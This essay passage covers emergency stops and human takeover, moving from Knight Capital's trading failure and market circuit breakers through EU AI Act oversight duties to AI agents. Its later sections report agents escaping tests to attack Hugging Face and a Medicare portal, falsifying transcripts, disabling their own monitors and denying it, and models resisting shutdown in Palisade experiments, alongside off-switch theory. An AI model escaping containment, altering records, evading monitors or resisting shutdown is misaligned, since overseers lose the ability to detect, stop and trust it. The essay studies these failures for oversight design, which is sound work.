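Knight had written new software for the program that sends orders to exchanges. A technician copied it to seven of the eight servers but missed the last, and nobody checked. The eighth server still held old code, unused since 2003, and a signal meant to activate the new software activated this code instead. The old code had once counted the shares it bought and stopped when it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere without retesting the old code, which now kept sending orders after a customer's order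 was filled. The program made more than four million trades in 154 stocks in response to 212 customer orders.

Starting at about 8 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. But the firm had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Soon after trading began, senior staff saw that something was wrong because an unusually large position was building up in one account. They tried to find the cause while the program was still sending orders. During the search, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly. The old code then started running on those servers too, and the losses grew faster.

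The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to a system that could block orders. The faulty trades left the firm with about $3.5 billion of shares it had bought and $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning them. If these positions built up at an even rate, they passed $2 million within the first second. An automatic block at that limit would have stopped the program before anyone looked at a screen, and no one would have needed to understand the fault.

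In effect, Knight's staff tried to repair a running process they did not understand, as an operator does when taking over a distillation column in trouble. Disconnecting the program would have been much easier, and it would have stopped the losses from growing without endangering anyone. An off switch is of little use if staff feel they must diagnose the fault before using it, and the SEC found that Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

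### Halts that disrupted other prices

On 24 August 2015, trading pauses themselves caused problems. Share prices fell steeply when the market opened, and the price bands for individual securities triggered 1,278 halts. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, 1,058 of these were in just 327 exchange-traded products, or about three halts per product. Most of these products are funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a share.

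A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its basket because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. To do this, they need to know what the shares in the basket are worth. That morning, many shares had not begun trading on the New York Stock Exchange, and trading in others was paused. Traders could not value the funds reliably, some stopped trying, and the prices of many funds fell far below the value of their holdings. Mary Jo White, then chair of the SEC, said that orderly trading in a fund "requires a smoothly functioning market" for its holdings (Markets Media, *SEC Eyes Limit Up / Limit Down Tweaks*, 2016).

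The price bands limit rises as well as falls, so a pause can also delay a recovery. Novick, De Jesus and colleagues (2015), who worked for the fund company BlackRock, saw 24 August 2015 as the first real chance to judge the reforms made after the crash of 2010, including the trading halts for single stocks.

The market-wide breaker did not halt trading when it arguably should have. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reproduces the summary of an SEC staff study, reports that the largest fund tracking the S&P 500 had fallen 7.8% by 9:35. The index itself, which the breaker relies on, had fallen only 5.2%, short of the 7% that triggers a halt. The New York Stock Exchange had opened only 38% of its stocks in the index by then, so the index still used Friday's closing prices, now three days old, for the rest.

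In 2017 the SEC changed how trading in a stock restarts after a pause. Under the old rules, other exchanges could resume trading ten minutes after the pause began, even if the stock's main exchange had not yet set a new price. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017), makes them wait for the main exchange unless that exchange has a technical fault, and forbids trading without price bands. The exchanges expected fewer repeat pauses as a result. A bad restart in a market can cause another halt, though it does not kill people as a bad restart at a chemical plant can.

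### The magnet effect

A trader who expects a halt may sell early to avoid being stuck with her shares. If enough traders do this, they push the price towards the threshold and trigger the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

A simple calculation shows how it can feed on itself. Suppose a trader thinks there is a probability q that trading will stop. If it does, she expects to lose an amount L because she cannot sell in time. Selling now costs her an amount c, because she has to accept a poor price. She sells early if:

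q × L > c

If being stuck in a halt would cost a trader 2% and selling now costs 0.5%, she sells once the chance of a halt exceeds 25%. Her sale lowers the price a little, which makes a halt more likely, and traders who were willing to wait at 25% may sell at 30%.

Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing give a fuller explanation in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. Their model has two kinds of investor, and the more optimistic kind borrows money to buy more shares. While the market is open, these optimists can make sure they are able to repay their loans by selling some shares whenever the price falls. They cannot do this during a halt, so they have to reduce their debts before it begins. The pessimists must then hold more of the shares, which they will do only at a lower price. Because everyone can foresee this, the price falls further and swings more widely before it reaches the threshold, so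 the breaker itself makes a halt more likely. But the investors in the model are so careful that there is little panic or error for a halt to interrupt. The model therefore explains how a breaker can do harm, but it is a poor guide to whether the harm outweighs the benefit.

China's market-wide circuit breaker appears to have encouraged selling. China introduced it at the start of January 2016 and dropped it within days, after it twice ended trading early. The threshold that closed the market for the day was only slightly beyond the one that caused a short pause, so investors who came back from the pause had good reason to sell at once. Chinese shares were also falling for other reasons, and nobody can say how far they would have fallen without the breaker.

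Statistical studies disagree about the magnet effect, and most of them look at daily price limits on single stocks or contracts rather than market-wide halts. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) describes a study of 439 stocks in Taiwan that found the effect at both the upper and lower limits, and another study that found it in South Korea. But Arak and Cook found no such effect in US Treasury bond futures, where prices tended to turn back as they neared the limit. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports that professional investors on the Tehran exchange contributed more to the effect than others did. That would make sense if the effect comes from traders who understand the rules and plan ahead.

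The effect is hard to measure because a price close to its limit has usually been moving fast, and whatever moved it may still be affecting it. Researchers need to know what the same price would have done without a limit, which simulations can show. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) found that breakers and price limits prevented falls about equally well when both used the same price range and time period. It also cites research in which a breaker on a whole index sometimes caused a sharp fall because traders hurried to sell before the breaker triggered. Results like these depend on how the researchers program the simulated traders.

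International comparisons are weaker evidence, because countries that expect market trouble may be more likely to adopt strict circuit breakers. *Critical Market Crashes* reports that countries with strict breakers, such as France, Switzerland and Israel, had some of the largest losses after the 1987 crash.

The American breakers had their first real trial in March 2020, during the coronavirus pandemic. They had stopped the whole market only once before, in October 1997, but did so four times that month, according to Moomoo's *What is Circuit Breakers?*. All four halts came at the 7% threshold, and none was followed by a second halt at 13% the same day. This is mildly reassuring, since a strong magnet effect might have drawn prices on to the next threshold. It doesn't show that the halts calmed anyone, because governments and central banks were also announcing emergency measures at the time.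 The New York Stock Exchange was satisfied enough with the pilot programme to ask in July 2021 to make the breakers permanent, as the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2021) records.

### What a pause needs in order to work

A market can stop because investors' holdings stay the same during the halt. An investor who owns 100 shares when trading halts still owns 100 when it resumes, although the halt may cost her money, especially if she has borrowed. A reactor does not stay the same when it is stopped, because its fuel continues to produce decay heat. Some AI agents can be paused as easily as a market. An agent that edits a private copy of a company's software can stop for a week, and the files will be unchanged. This is not true of an agent that is halfway through moving customer accounts or that runs a service people need every minute.

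The exchange controls the pause. Every order passes through its computers, so it can stop all the trading programs at once without the firms' cooperation and without knowing which program is at fault. Knight had to stop its own program, and it hesitated. A reactor's protective system can also work independently of the main controller. For AI agents, the nearest equivalent is a gateway that every action must pass through, run by someone other than the team that wants the task finished. It could block all further actions, whatever the agent tried to do. But an agent may work through several companies' systems, and no single body controls its access to all of them. Pausing it in one place could leave it active elsewhere, much as individual stocks kept falling after the futures market paused.

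Exchanges also set their triggers in advance, so nobody has to decide during a crisis whether to halt trading. This works for a reactor, where engineers can choose limits for temperature and pressure. It is harder for an AI agent, because no single number measures the harm it might do. Simple counts could still catch many problems. The SEC noted that Knight had no control comparing the orders leaving its program with those entering it. Such a control would have caught 212 orders turning into millions. A company could similarly limit how much money an agent spends, how many files it deletes or how many outside computers it contacts, and stop it automatically at the limit. These limits would miss an agent that does serious damage in a few ordinary-looking steps.

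An agent that can predict when it will be paused might also rush to finish before the limit stops it, like a trader near a threshold. The market studies provide no evidence on whether AI agents would do this, but developers could test for it by telling an agent about a limit and checking whether its behaviour changes as the limit approaches. The price bands suggest a partial remedy, since they restrict trading for 15 seconds before they stop it. A company could first stop an agent from changing anything, while still letting it read files and answer questions, and halt it fully only if the problem persisted.

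Finally, people have to be able to use the time. During a 15-minute halt, brokers can call their clients, get new instructions and collect money to cover losses. Each investor has to reassess only her own holdings, and nobody needs to work out what all the trading programs were doing. The person who reviews a paused agent has a harder job, because she may have to understand hours of its work before deciding whether to let it continue. She can take days if the work can wait, but the staff of a reactor have only as long as the cooling lasts.

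## What the law requires and whether it tests takeover

European rules already require trading firms to have a switch that cancels their programs' orders. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, extends the idea of a stop button to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that rank job applicants or protect the water supply. Its oversight duties come close to requiring a human fallback, but they set no standard for how fast a person must be able to act and do not require drills.

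### Article 14, duty by duty

The European Commission's *Article 14*, as amended up to July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. A provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must enable overseers to do several things, each only "as appropriate and proportionate".

The people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies. This helps them notice a failure, though the article sets no time limit for noticing it. The duty also concerns the AI rather than the plant, so an operator may know exactly when an optimizer becomes unreliable and still not know how a distillation column behaves at the optimizer's settings.

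The overseers must also be able to "remain aware" that people tend to rely too much on AI. A warning in the manual might satisfy this requirement, but it would not give operators any practice at taking over.

The provider must help overseers interpret the system's output correctly, which could shorten the time they need to understand a problem. When the output is a risk score, interpreting it is much of the overseer's job. But a controller's output is a valve position or a pump speed, which an operator can read correctly without being able to tell whether it is a good choice.

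The law requires that overseers be free to ignore, override or reverse the system's decisions. This requirement covers authority, one of the conditions for a takeover, but not skill. Some decisions also can't be reversed, such as one that has already released water from a tank.

Finally, they must be able to intervene, or to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". This is the closest the article comes to requiring a recoverable state, but the Act does not define a safe state or specify how long it must last. Read literally, the article requires the AI system to halt safely. A stopped program is harmless in itself, but the pumps it was controlling may still be dangerous.

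Because that duty contains an "or", a system that people can stop but not take over appears to meet it. Article 14 therefore doesn't clearly require takeover. A regulator could still demand takeover where stopping is dangerous, because the article requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

The law is more precise about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, requiring at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Legislation can waive this requirement for policing and border control. The article sets no such number for reaction time or hours of practice.

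### The duties of the organisation that uses the system

A water company that buys an AI controller is a deployer. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. This is the Act's nearest equivalent to the skill condition. An authority could reasonably read "competence" as the ability to run the process by hand, but the article does not explicitly require that ability, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own staff.

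Deployers also have a duty that makes some kind of fallback necessary in practice. If a deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend the system's use. A company can easily suspend software that ranks job applicants, but a water company has to keep supplying water, so it can suspend its AI only if people or simpler controls can do the AI's work.

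Deployers must keep the system's logs for at least six months. That may be too short for a slow-moving optimizer. The one in the fictional column had been changing the settings for eight months when it failed, so by then the company could lawfully have deleted the logs of the first two months of changes.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the law and weakened a related duty. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they only have to take measures that support such knowledge, and need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* confirms from the consolidated text that the staffing duty remains.

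### Which systems the duties cover, and from when

The duties in both articles were due to apply from August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, including water, gas, heating and electricity supply | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products such as lifts, and AI systems that are themselves such products | 2 August 2028 |

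These dates are fixed. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to count on another delay if the standards are late again.

Many systems will be exempt for longer. A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The rule is hard to apply to a learned controller, because its provider might retrain it on new data and argue that the design is the same, even though the retraining could move a plant to an unfamiliar operating point.

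An optimizer may also fall outside the high-risk class. For infrastructure, the Act's high-risk class covers AI used as a "safety component". The Omnibus defines this as a part meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure endangers them. According to its preamble, software meant only to optimize performance has no safety function.

The Commission published draft guidelines in May 2026 on which systems are covered. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the draft covers an infrastructure system only if it directly protects the physical installation and the government has designated the organisation using it as critical. Systems that only optimise cost or efficiency are excluded. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a list of examples, includes a pressure sensor for water pipes and a program that adjusts traffic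 lights. It excludes a program that forecasts electricity demand to optimise a grid, because other systems handle the grid's core safety functions.

That reasoning makes sense for preventing accidents that the AI causes directly, but it works badly for human fallback. A separate protective system can stop a plant before it explodes, but somebody still has to run the process after the optimizer fails. The draft might therefore require no human oversight of the optimizer that has changed the operators' work most. Chemical plants are also not among the listed infrastructure uses, so an optimizer like the one at Yokkaichi would probably be covered in Europe only if it counted as a safety component of a regulated product, such as pressure equipment.

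The product rules seem to reach further than the infrastructure rules, for which the draft guidelines start from the provider's stated purpose. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* gives the example of software that improves combustion in a household gas appliance. This software is high-risk even if its provider describes it purely as a way to save fuel, because a failure could release carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. The same reasoning would make many industrial optimizers high-risk.

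General-purpose AI is also high-risk if its provider does not consistently exclude high-risk uses in its instructions and advertising, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* adds that the draft treats several AI agents with linked actions as one system, so a provider can't avoid the duties by splitting a controller into harmless-looking parts.

The European Commission still presents its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* as a draft, and public consultation on it ran until 23 July 2026. The draft covers which systems are high-risk. The Commission also has to issue guidelines on how to apply Articles 14 and 26, and those will matter more for takeover.

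### Emergency stops on machines

The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 sets more concrete rules for stopping machines. Most machines must have an emergency stop that people can see and reach quickly and that works in every operating mode. It must stop the hazardous process as fast as possible without creating further risks. It must stay engaged until someone deliberately releases it, and releasing it must not restart the machine. Manufacturers may leave out the emergency stop where it would not reduce the risk.

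The regulation names the process, whereas Article 14 refers only to the AI system. An inspector can press the button, time how long the machine takes to stop and check what state it ends up in. The regulation also treats the emergency stop as a backup to other safeguards and forbids using it to replace them. It doesn't test whether a person can take over, and it doesn't need to, because a stopped machine such as a saw can stay off until someone repairs it.

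The Omnibus has largely moved AI in machinery out of the AI Act and into this regulation. By August 2028, the Commission must add requirements that reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including those on oversight. Article 26 is not on the list of provisions to carry over, so the requirement for a stop button may survive without the duty to assign competent people to operate it.

### American laws

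California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to build in, before training began, the ability to carry out a "full shutdown". This meant ending the training and operation of the model and all modified versions under the developer's control, but not copies held by others. Developers would also have had to consider that a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, but nobody would have had to show that the infrastructure could run without the model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting among other things that it singled out models by size and cost, whether or not people used them for anything risky.

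SB 53, which he signed a year later, dropped the shutdown duty. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours for such reports and also doesn't require developers to be able to shut a model down. These reports may help prevent later incidents, but they arrive too late to help anyone take over during the incident being reported.

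Montana considered something much closer to a takeover rule. The early text of its Right to Compute Act, like a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council, an association of mostly conservative state legislators, would have required anyone deploying AI to control infrastructure to be able to disable it and return to human control within a reasonable time. The version that became law in 2025 requires only a reasonable risk management policy that considers recognised standards, so descriptions of the act as a shutdown law fit the drafts better than the statute. The drafts did not define "reasonable", but a court could at least have asked how long the return to human control took.

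### Whether such duties assume too much of people

Critics think provisions like Article 14 demand something people cannot do. Green makes this argument about government algorithms, and it applies here with little change. Overseers who cannot judge a system's decisions end up taking the blame for failures they had little control over, a position Elish calls the moral crumple zone. Article 26 might make this worse because it requires deployers to assign oversight to particular people before anything goes wrong.

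A 2025 experiment by the Commission's own research service, the Joint Research Centre, gives the critics some support. Human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI. They were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. They had time to think and were working in their own fields, which should have made errors easier to catch than in a control room at night. But an unfair recommendation can be harder to spot than a tank running dry, because it can look ordinary to someone who sees only a few cases.

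Under the draft guidelines, adding a person to the process does not take a system out of the high-risk class. This prevents one abuse that Green feared, in which a company uses a nominal overseer to avoid the rest of the Act.

Defenders of the duty point out that Article 14 addresses the provider. If no person can oversee a controller effectively, the provider has designed it wrongly and must change it, perhaps by keeping it within settings that operators know. On this reading, the law bars the provider from selling the system until people can oversee it effectively, rather than presuming that they can. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, argues a related point from the employer's side, that the human in the loop needs a real job.

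The wording favours the defenders, since "effectively" would mean little if a provider could satisfy it with a manual and a button. Practice so far looks closer to what the critics expect. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies asked to show human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart. Providers will also mostly assess their own compliance. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems currently need an outside assessor, so a provider of water controllers can declare its own product compliant. Much therefore depends on whether the coming standards and guidelines allow documents as proof of effective oversight or require a measured result.

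### A water utility that complies on paper

A hypothetical utility uses an AI controller to run the pumps that fill a town's drinking-water tank. The supplier sells the controller as a way to keep pipe pressure within safe limits and save electricity. The government has designated the utility as critical, so the controller is probably high-risk under the draft guidelines.

The utility's arrangements fit the wording of Articles 14 and 26. It has a manual that describes the controller's limits, and its training course includes a slide on over-reliance. A screen explains each pump setting. Operators may override any setting, and a red button stops the program and leaves the pumps at their last speed. Two experienced people on every shift have written authority to press the button.

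The tank holds 6,000 cubic metres. Operators used to have it 60% full by six in the morning, before people got up and turned on their taps. The controller has learned to let it fall to 25% and to refill it later, when electricity is cheaper. Below 10%, pressure drops in the higher streets, and dirty water can seep into the pipes through leaks. During the morning peak, 600 cubic metres an hour more leave the tank than the pumps put in at their last speed. The time budget is:

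time budget = (level at failure − 10%) × 6,000 ÷ 600 hours

In a simulator drill, the controller freezes at six o'clock without raising an alarm. The operator on shift takes 20 minutes to notice. She needs another 50 to work out what is happening, because she has never seen the tank so low at that hour and suspects a faulty sensor. She then sends a colleague to start two more pumps by hand at a station across town, which takes 35 minutes.

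| | Tank at the old level | Tank at the controller's level |
|---|---|---|
| Level at 6 a.m. | 60% | 25% |
| Time budget | 300 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Time the operator takes | 105 minutes | 105 minutes |
| Result | Succeeds with more than three hours to spare | Fails by 15 minutes |

She would probably have been faster at the old level, where nothing would have made her doubt the sensor. The red button wouldn't have helped, because it would have halted the program but left the pumps as the frozen program had left them, and the tank would have kept draining.

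The utility can fix this cheaply. It could forbid the controller to let the tank fall below 35%, which would give the operator 150 minutes but give up some of the electricity savings. It could also install a simple level switch that starts the extra pumps at 20%, whatever the controller does. The switch would be a return to control by rules, and the operator would no longer have to act within the 90 minutes.

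An auditor who looked only at documents would have found none of this. The auditor might work for the national authority that enforces the Act, for an insurer or for the utility's own board, and could ask for evidence of a different kind:

| Requirement | What the utility has | What an auditor could demand |
|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor | A manual | The measured time from a silent failure until someone notices |
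| Resist over-reliance | A training slide | The share of planted faults that operators catch |
| Interpret the output | A screen with explanations | Operators' predictions of the tank level an hour ahead, compared with what happened |
| Override | Written permission | Records of real overrides, and of what managers did afterwards |
| Stop in a safe state | A red button | A test of how long the network stays safe after someone presses it, from the lowest level the controller may use |
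| Competent staff | Names on a rota | Hours each person has spent running the pumps by hand in the past year |

The starting point of each drill matters most. If the utility fills the tank to 60% first, it will pass and could even run for 72 hours without AI. The auditor should therefore pick the starting states from the controller's logs and include the worst ones. Six months of logs might include a winter but no summer, when people water their gardens and the tank drains faster, so the auditor would want at least a year.

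One successful drill also proves little. Suppose the utility's safety case assumes that operators fail no more than one time in ten, the figure that HSE treats as usual. If they really failed that often, they would still pass n independent drills in a row with probability:

0.9ⁿ

If operators fail one drill in ten, their chance of completing n drills without a failure is 0.9^n, which first falls below 5% at n = 29. A utility that wants to show with 95% confidence that its operators fail less than one time in ten therefore needs 29 drills without a failure, spread over different crews and starting states. That is about one simulator drill every two weeks for a year. Retraining the controller could move the tank to levels that none of those drills covered, and the utility would then have to repeat at least some of them.

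## Whether people notice in time and the system can be stopped

The water utility's drills assume that the controller doesn't try to hide its failure and that it stops when someone presses the button. Both assumptions are reasonable for a plant controller. It can mask a fault, for example by opening a steam valve a little further each day, but it doesn't alter its logs or try to keep itself running. But AI agents have altered records during a real incident, and some have prevented their own shutdown in experiments.

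### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents that were supposed to have no access to the internet. Some of them got out and attacked Hugging Face. The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives the main times, in UTC:

- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raises an alert about activity inside the research network. Staff trace it to a cybersecurity test, but the on-call team advises that the test can continue.
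- **5 July:** While investigating an outage, staff discover that agents have taken over a shared internal service. They take it offline and rebuild it, and cyber tests resume on 7 July.
- **8 July:** Agents reach the public internet.
- **11 July:** Agents obtain confidential data from Hugging Face's systems at 4:38 a.m. and run their first command there at 4:07 p.m. The intrusion lasts until 13 July.
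- **16 July:** Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it. OpenAI gets in touch the next day, as a customer worried about its own data.
- **19 July:** An alert at 12:03 p.m. points to unusual activity inside OpenAI. Staff begin stopping the tests at 5:37 p.m.
- **20 July:** OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents attacked Hugging Face.

The alert on 19 July was about later activity on OpenAI's own systems. The company therefore discovered its part in the attack a week after the intrusion ended, while investigating something else.

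Staff had more time than these dates suggest. Two weeks passed between the first alert and the intrusion, and on 19 July staff stopped the first runs about five and a half hours after an alert. They spent most of the delay working out what was happening. On 5 July staff shut down the compromised service, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise the significance of the agents communicating with each other. The tests restarted, and the agents found another way out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or did not act on, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

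### Eight weeks to discover a breach

The delay was longer in Australia. On 18 June (early on 19 June local time), an OpenAI agent doing research on medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and test runs. On 10 September, the company emailed the agency that runs Medicare at an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and nobody there saw the message until the following afternoon. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

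The agency had not noticed the breach either. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

The table compares these delays with the drill at the hypothetical water utility.

| Case | Time before the harm was done | Time people took |
|---|---|---|
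| Water tank (hypothetical) | 90 minutes | 105 minutes to start the extra pumps |
| Hugging Face, from the agents' first command | Under 13 hours until they had administrator access to several clusters of servers | About 9 days to identify whose agents they were |
| Medicare portal | Perhaps an hour | Up to 54 days to discover the breach |

People eventually notice when a tank runs low because the water pressure drops. But copying a file leaves the original in place, so a breach can go unnoticed until somebody looks for it.

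OpenAI has since set itself much shorter targets. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag worrying activity, and staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. A total of one hour would leave 30 minutes to spare at the water tank, but would be far too slow for the earlier example of a process that reaches its limit in 10 minutes. The company is also working on a way to end tests automatically if the people it alerts do not respond, so that stopping a test depends less on a person. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That is encouraging, though the company already knew what to look for when it made the estimate.

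Outsiders have found some of the incidents. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers discovered about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki that had received some 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI had not disclosed the posts. In September the research lab Transluce found signs of agent activity on American government websites beyond what OpenAI had announced, though it could not clearly attribute some of this activity to OpenAI (Huamani and Burke, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, 2026). A month later OpenAI disclosed two more incidents that it rated critical and had taken months to discover or disclose (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026).

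METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many tasks agents completed properly. The known detection delays may also be misleading, because they leave out any incidents still undiscovered.

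### Records that an agent can change

People who notice a problem still have to find out what happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR and Redwood Research, examines the attack on Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in just over five days, or roughly nine a minute. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. The investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts of the agents' work, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

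The agents had also tried to falsify their transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found that they had succeeded, always on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts examined. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Both reports indicate that the attempts were aimed at the program that scored the test, and OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to mislead human reviewers. But a person who relied on an altered transcript could still be misled. An investigator therefore needs records that the agent cannot write to, just as a safety instrumented system needs its own sensors.

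The attack began in a test, but the agents broke into real systems, and nobody had designed the test to provoke deception. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports an example from ordinary work. In October, two OpenAI agents weakened or removed the monitoring of their own coding jobs, and one denied it. The company could not say whether they were evading oversight or following instructions too eagerly.

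### The off-switch game

Once someone has noticed the problem, the system has to stop when told to. Researchers studied this in theory long before AI agents were widely used. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, asked when a machine would have a reason not to disable its off switch.

In their model, a robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person. U may be positive or negative, and the robot does not know which. It can act immediately, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait, so that the person can either allow it or press the switch. If the person knows U and always decides correctly, then on average waiting is at least as good as anything the robot could do alone:

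E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

E means the average over everything the robot considers possible. The left side is the value of waiting, because the person allows good actions and blocks bad ones. The right side is the value of acting or switching off, whichever is higher. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Its uncertainty about what people want gives it a reason to let them decide.

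People also make mistakes. Suppose an agent thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of costing 10. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability ε, then:

value of waiting = 0.6 × 10 × (1 − ε) − 0.4 × 10 × ε = 6 − 10ε

Waiting is better as long as the person is wrong less than 40% of the time. If the agent is 95% sure that its plan is good, the limit falls to 5%. A more confident agent will therefore defer only to a more reliable person.

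If the operator of a superhuman system has no sound basis for judging it, as Bainbridge argued, and can only guess, ε is 0.5 and the agent in the first example would do better to act without asking her. So the same inability to judge the system that makes it hard for people to take over could also give the system a reason to ignore them when they try to stop it.

The size of the possible loss also matters. If failure of the plan that is 95% likely to succeed meant losing 100 instead of 10, waiting would be better as long as the person is wrong less than about 34% of the time. An agent that took the risk of disaster seriously would have more reason to accept a halt.

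Critics have questioned several of the model's assumptions. Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that an agent may ignore a shutdown command if its programmers misdescribed what it should be uncertain about. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Andrew Garber and colleagues, drops the assumption that the person sees everything relevant. An agent that knows more than the person may then avoid shutdown even if she reasons perfectly from what she can see. Most people who supervise an agent see less than it does, since they have not followed each step of its work. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, the philosopher Sven Neth adds that an agent might not value learning what people want, or might doubt that waiting would help it learn this.

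The off-switch game also describes today's agents poorly. Developers train them to complete tasks and follow instructions, and do not give them explicit probabilities about human preferences. The game shows that a machine could have a good reason to accept being stopped, but developers would have to build one that reasons that way.

### Why an agent might care about the button

An agent does not need a fear of death to resist a shutdown. It is enough that being stopped would prevent it from finishing its task. Suppose the agent expects someone to press the button with probability q, and that disabling the button has a cost c. It gains by disabling the button if:

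q × (value of finishing − value of being stopped) > c

If finishing is worth 10 to the agent, being stopped is worth 1, and the chance of a shutdown is 20%, the agent would give up as much as 1.8 to avoid the shutdown. A trader who sells before a trading halt makes the same calculation.

Designers could reward the agent for being stopped, but if they set the reward too high, it has a reason to get someone to press the button. They would have to make being stopped exactly as valuable to the agent as continuing, and any small change in the task could make the two unequal. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more general version of this difficulty in *The Shutdown Problem*. Agents whose preferences meet a few conditions that look harmless will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even when they must give up something they value to do so. More patient agents will give up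 more, which is a problem because patience is useful in long tasks.

Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between a shorter and a longer run, but still to prefer good work to bad work when runs are the same length. Having no preference is different from valuing the two equally. Someone who cannot decide between two very different careers will usually still be undecided if one offers slightly more pay, whereas someone who valued them exactly equally would choose the better-paid one. An agent with this kind of gap in its preferences would not give anything up to make its run longer or shorter. Thornley and colleagues have trained simple simulated agents to behave roughly this way in small grid worlds. No one has yet shown that the same training would work reliably on the large models used in today's agents, or that its effects would survive later training for persistence.

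### Experiments on shutdown resistance

Palisade Research, an American organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether existing models let people stop them. In the experiments, a model works on a few simple problems and is told partway through that its computer will shut down before it can finish. In an early version from 2025, OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when its instructions did not mention allowing one, and in 7 of 100 when they told it to allow the shutdown.

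Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that the models were confused because they had been told both to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that made finishing impossible. When the researchers told the models that allowing the shutdown took priority over the task, the resistance disappeared in the models they tested.

Palisade then tested thirteen models in more than 100,000 runs for a much larger study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026). Clearer and stronger instructions made a large difference, as the critics had predicted. But even with an explicit instruction not to interfere, resistance rates varied widely between models and reached 97%. Models were also less likely to obey when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers normally put standing rules, than when it came from the user.

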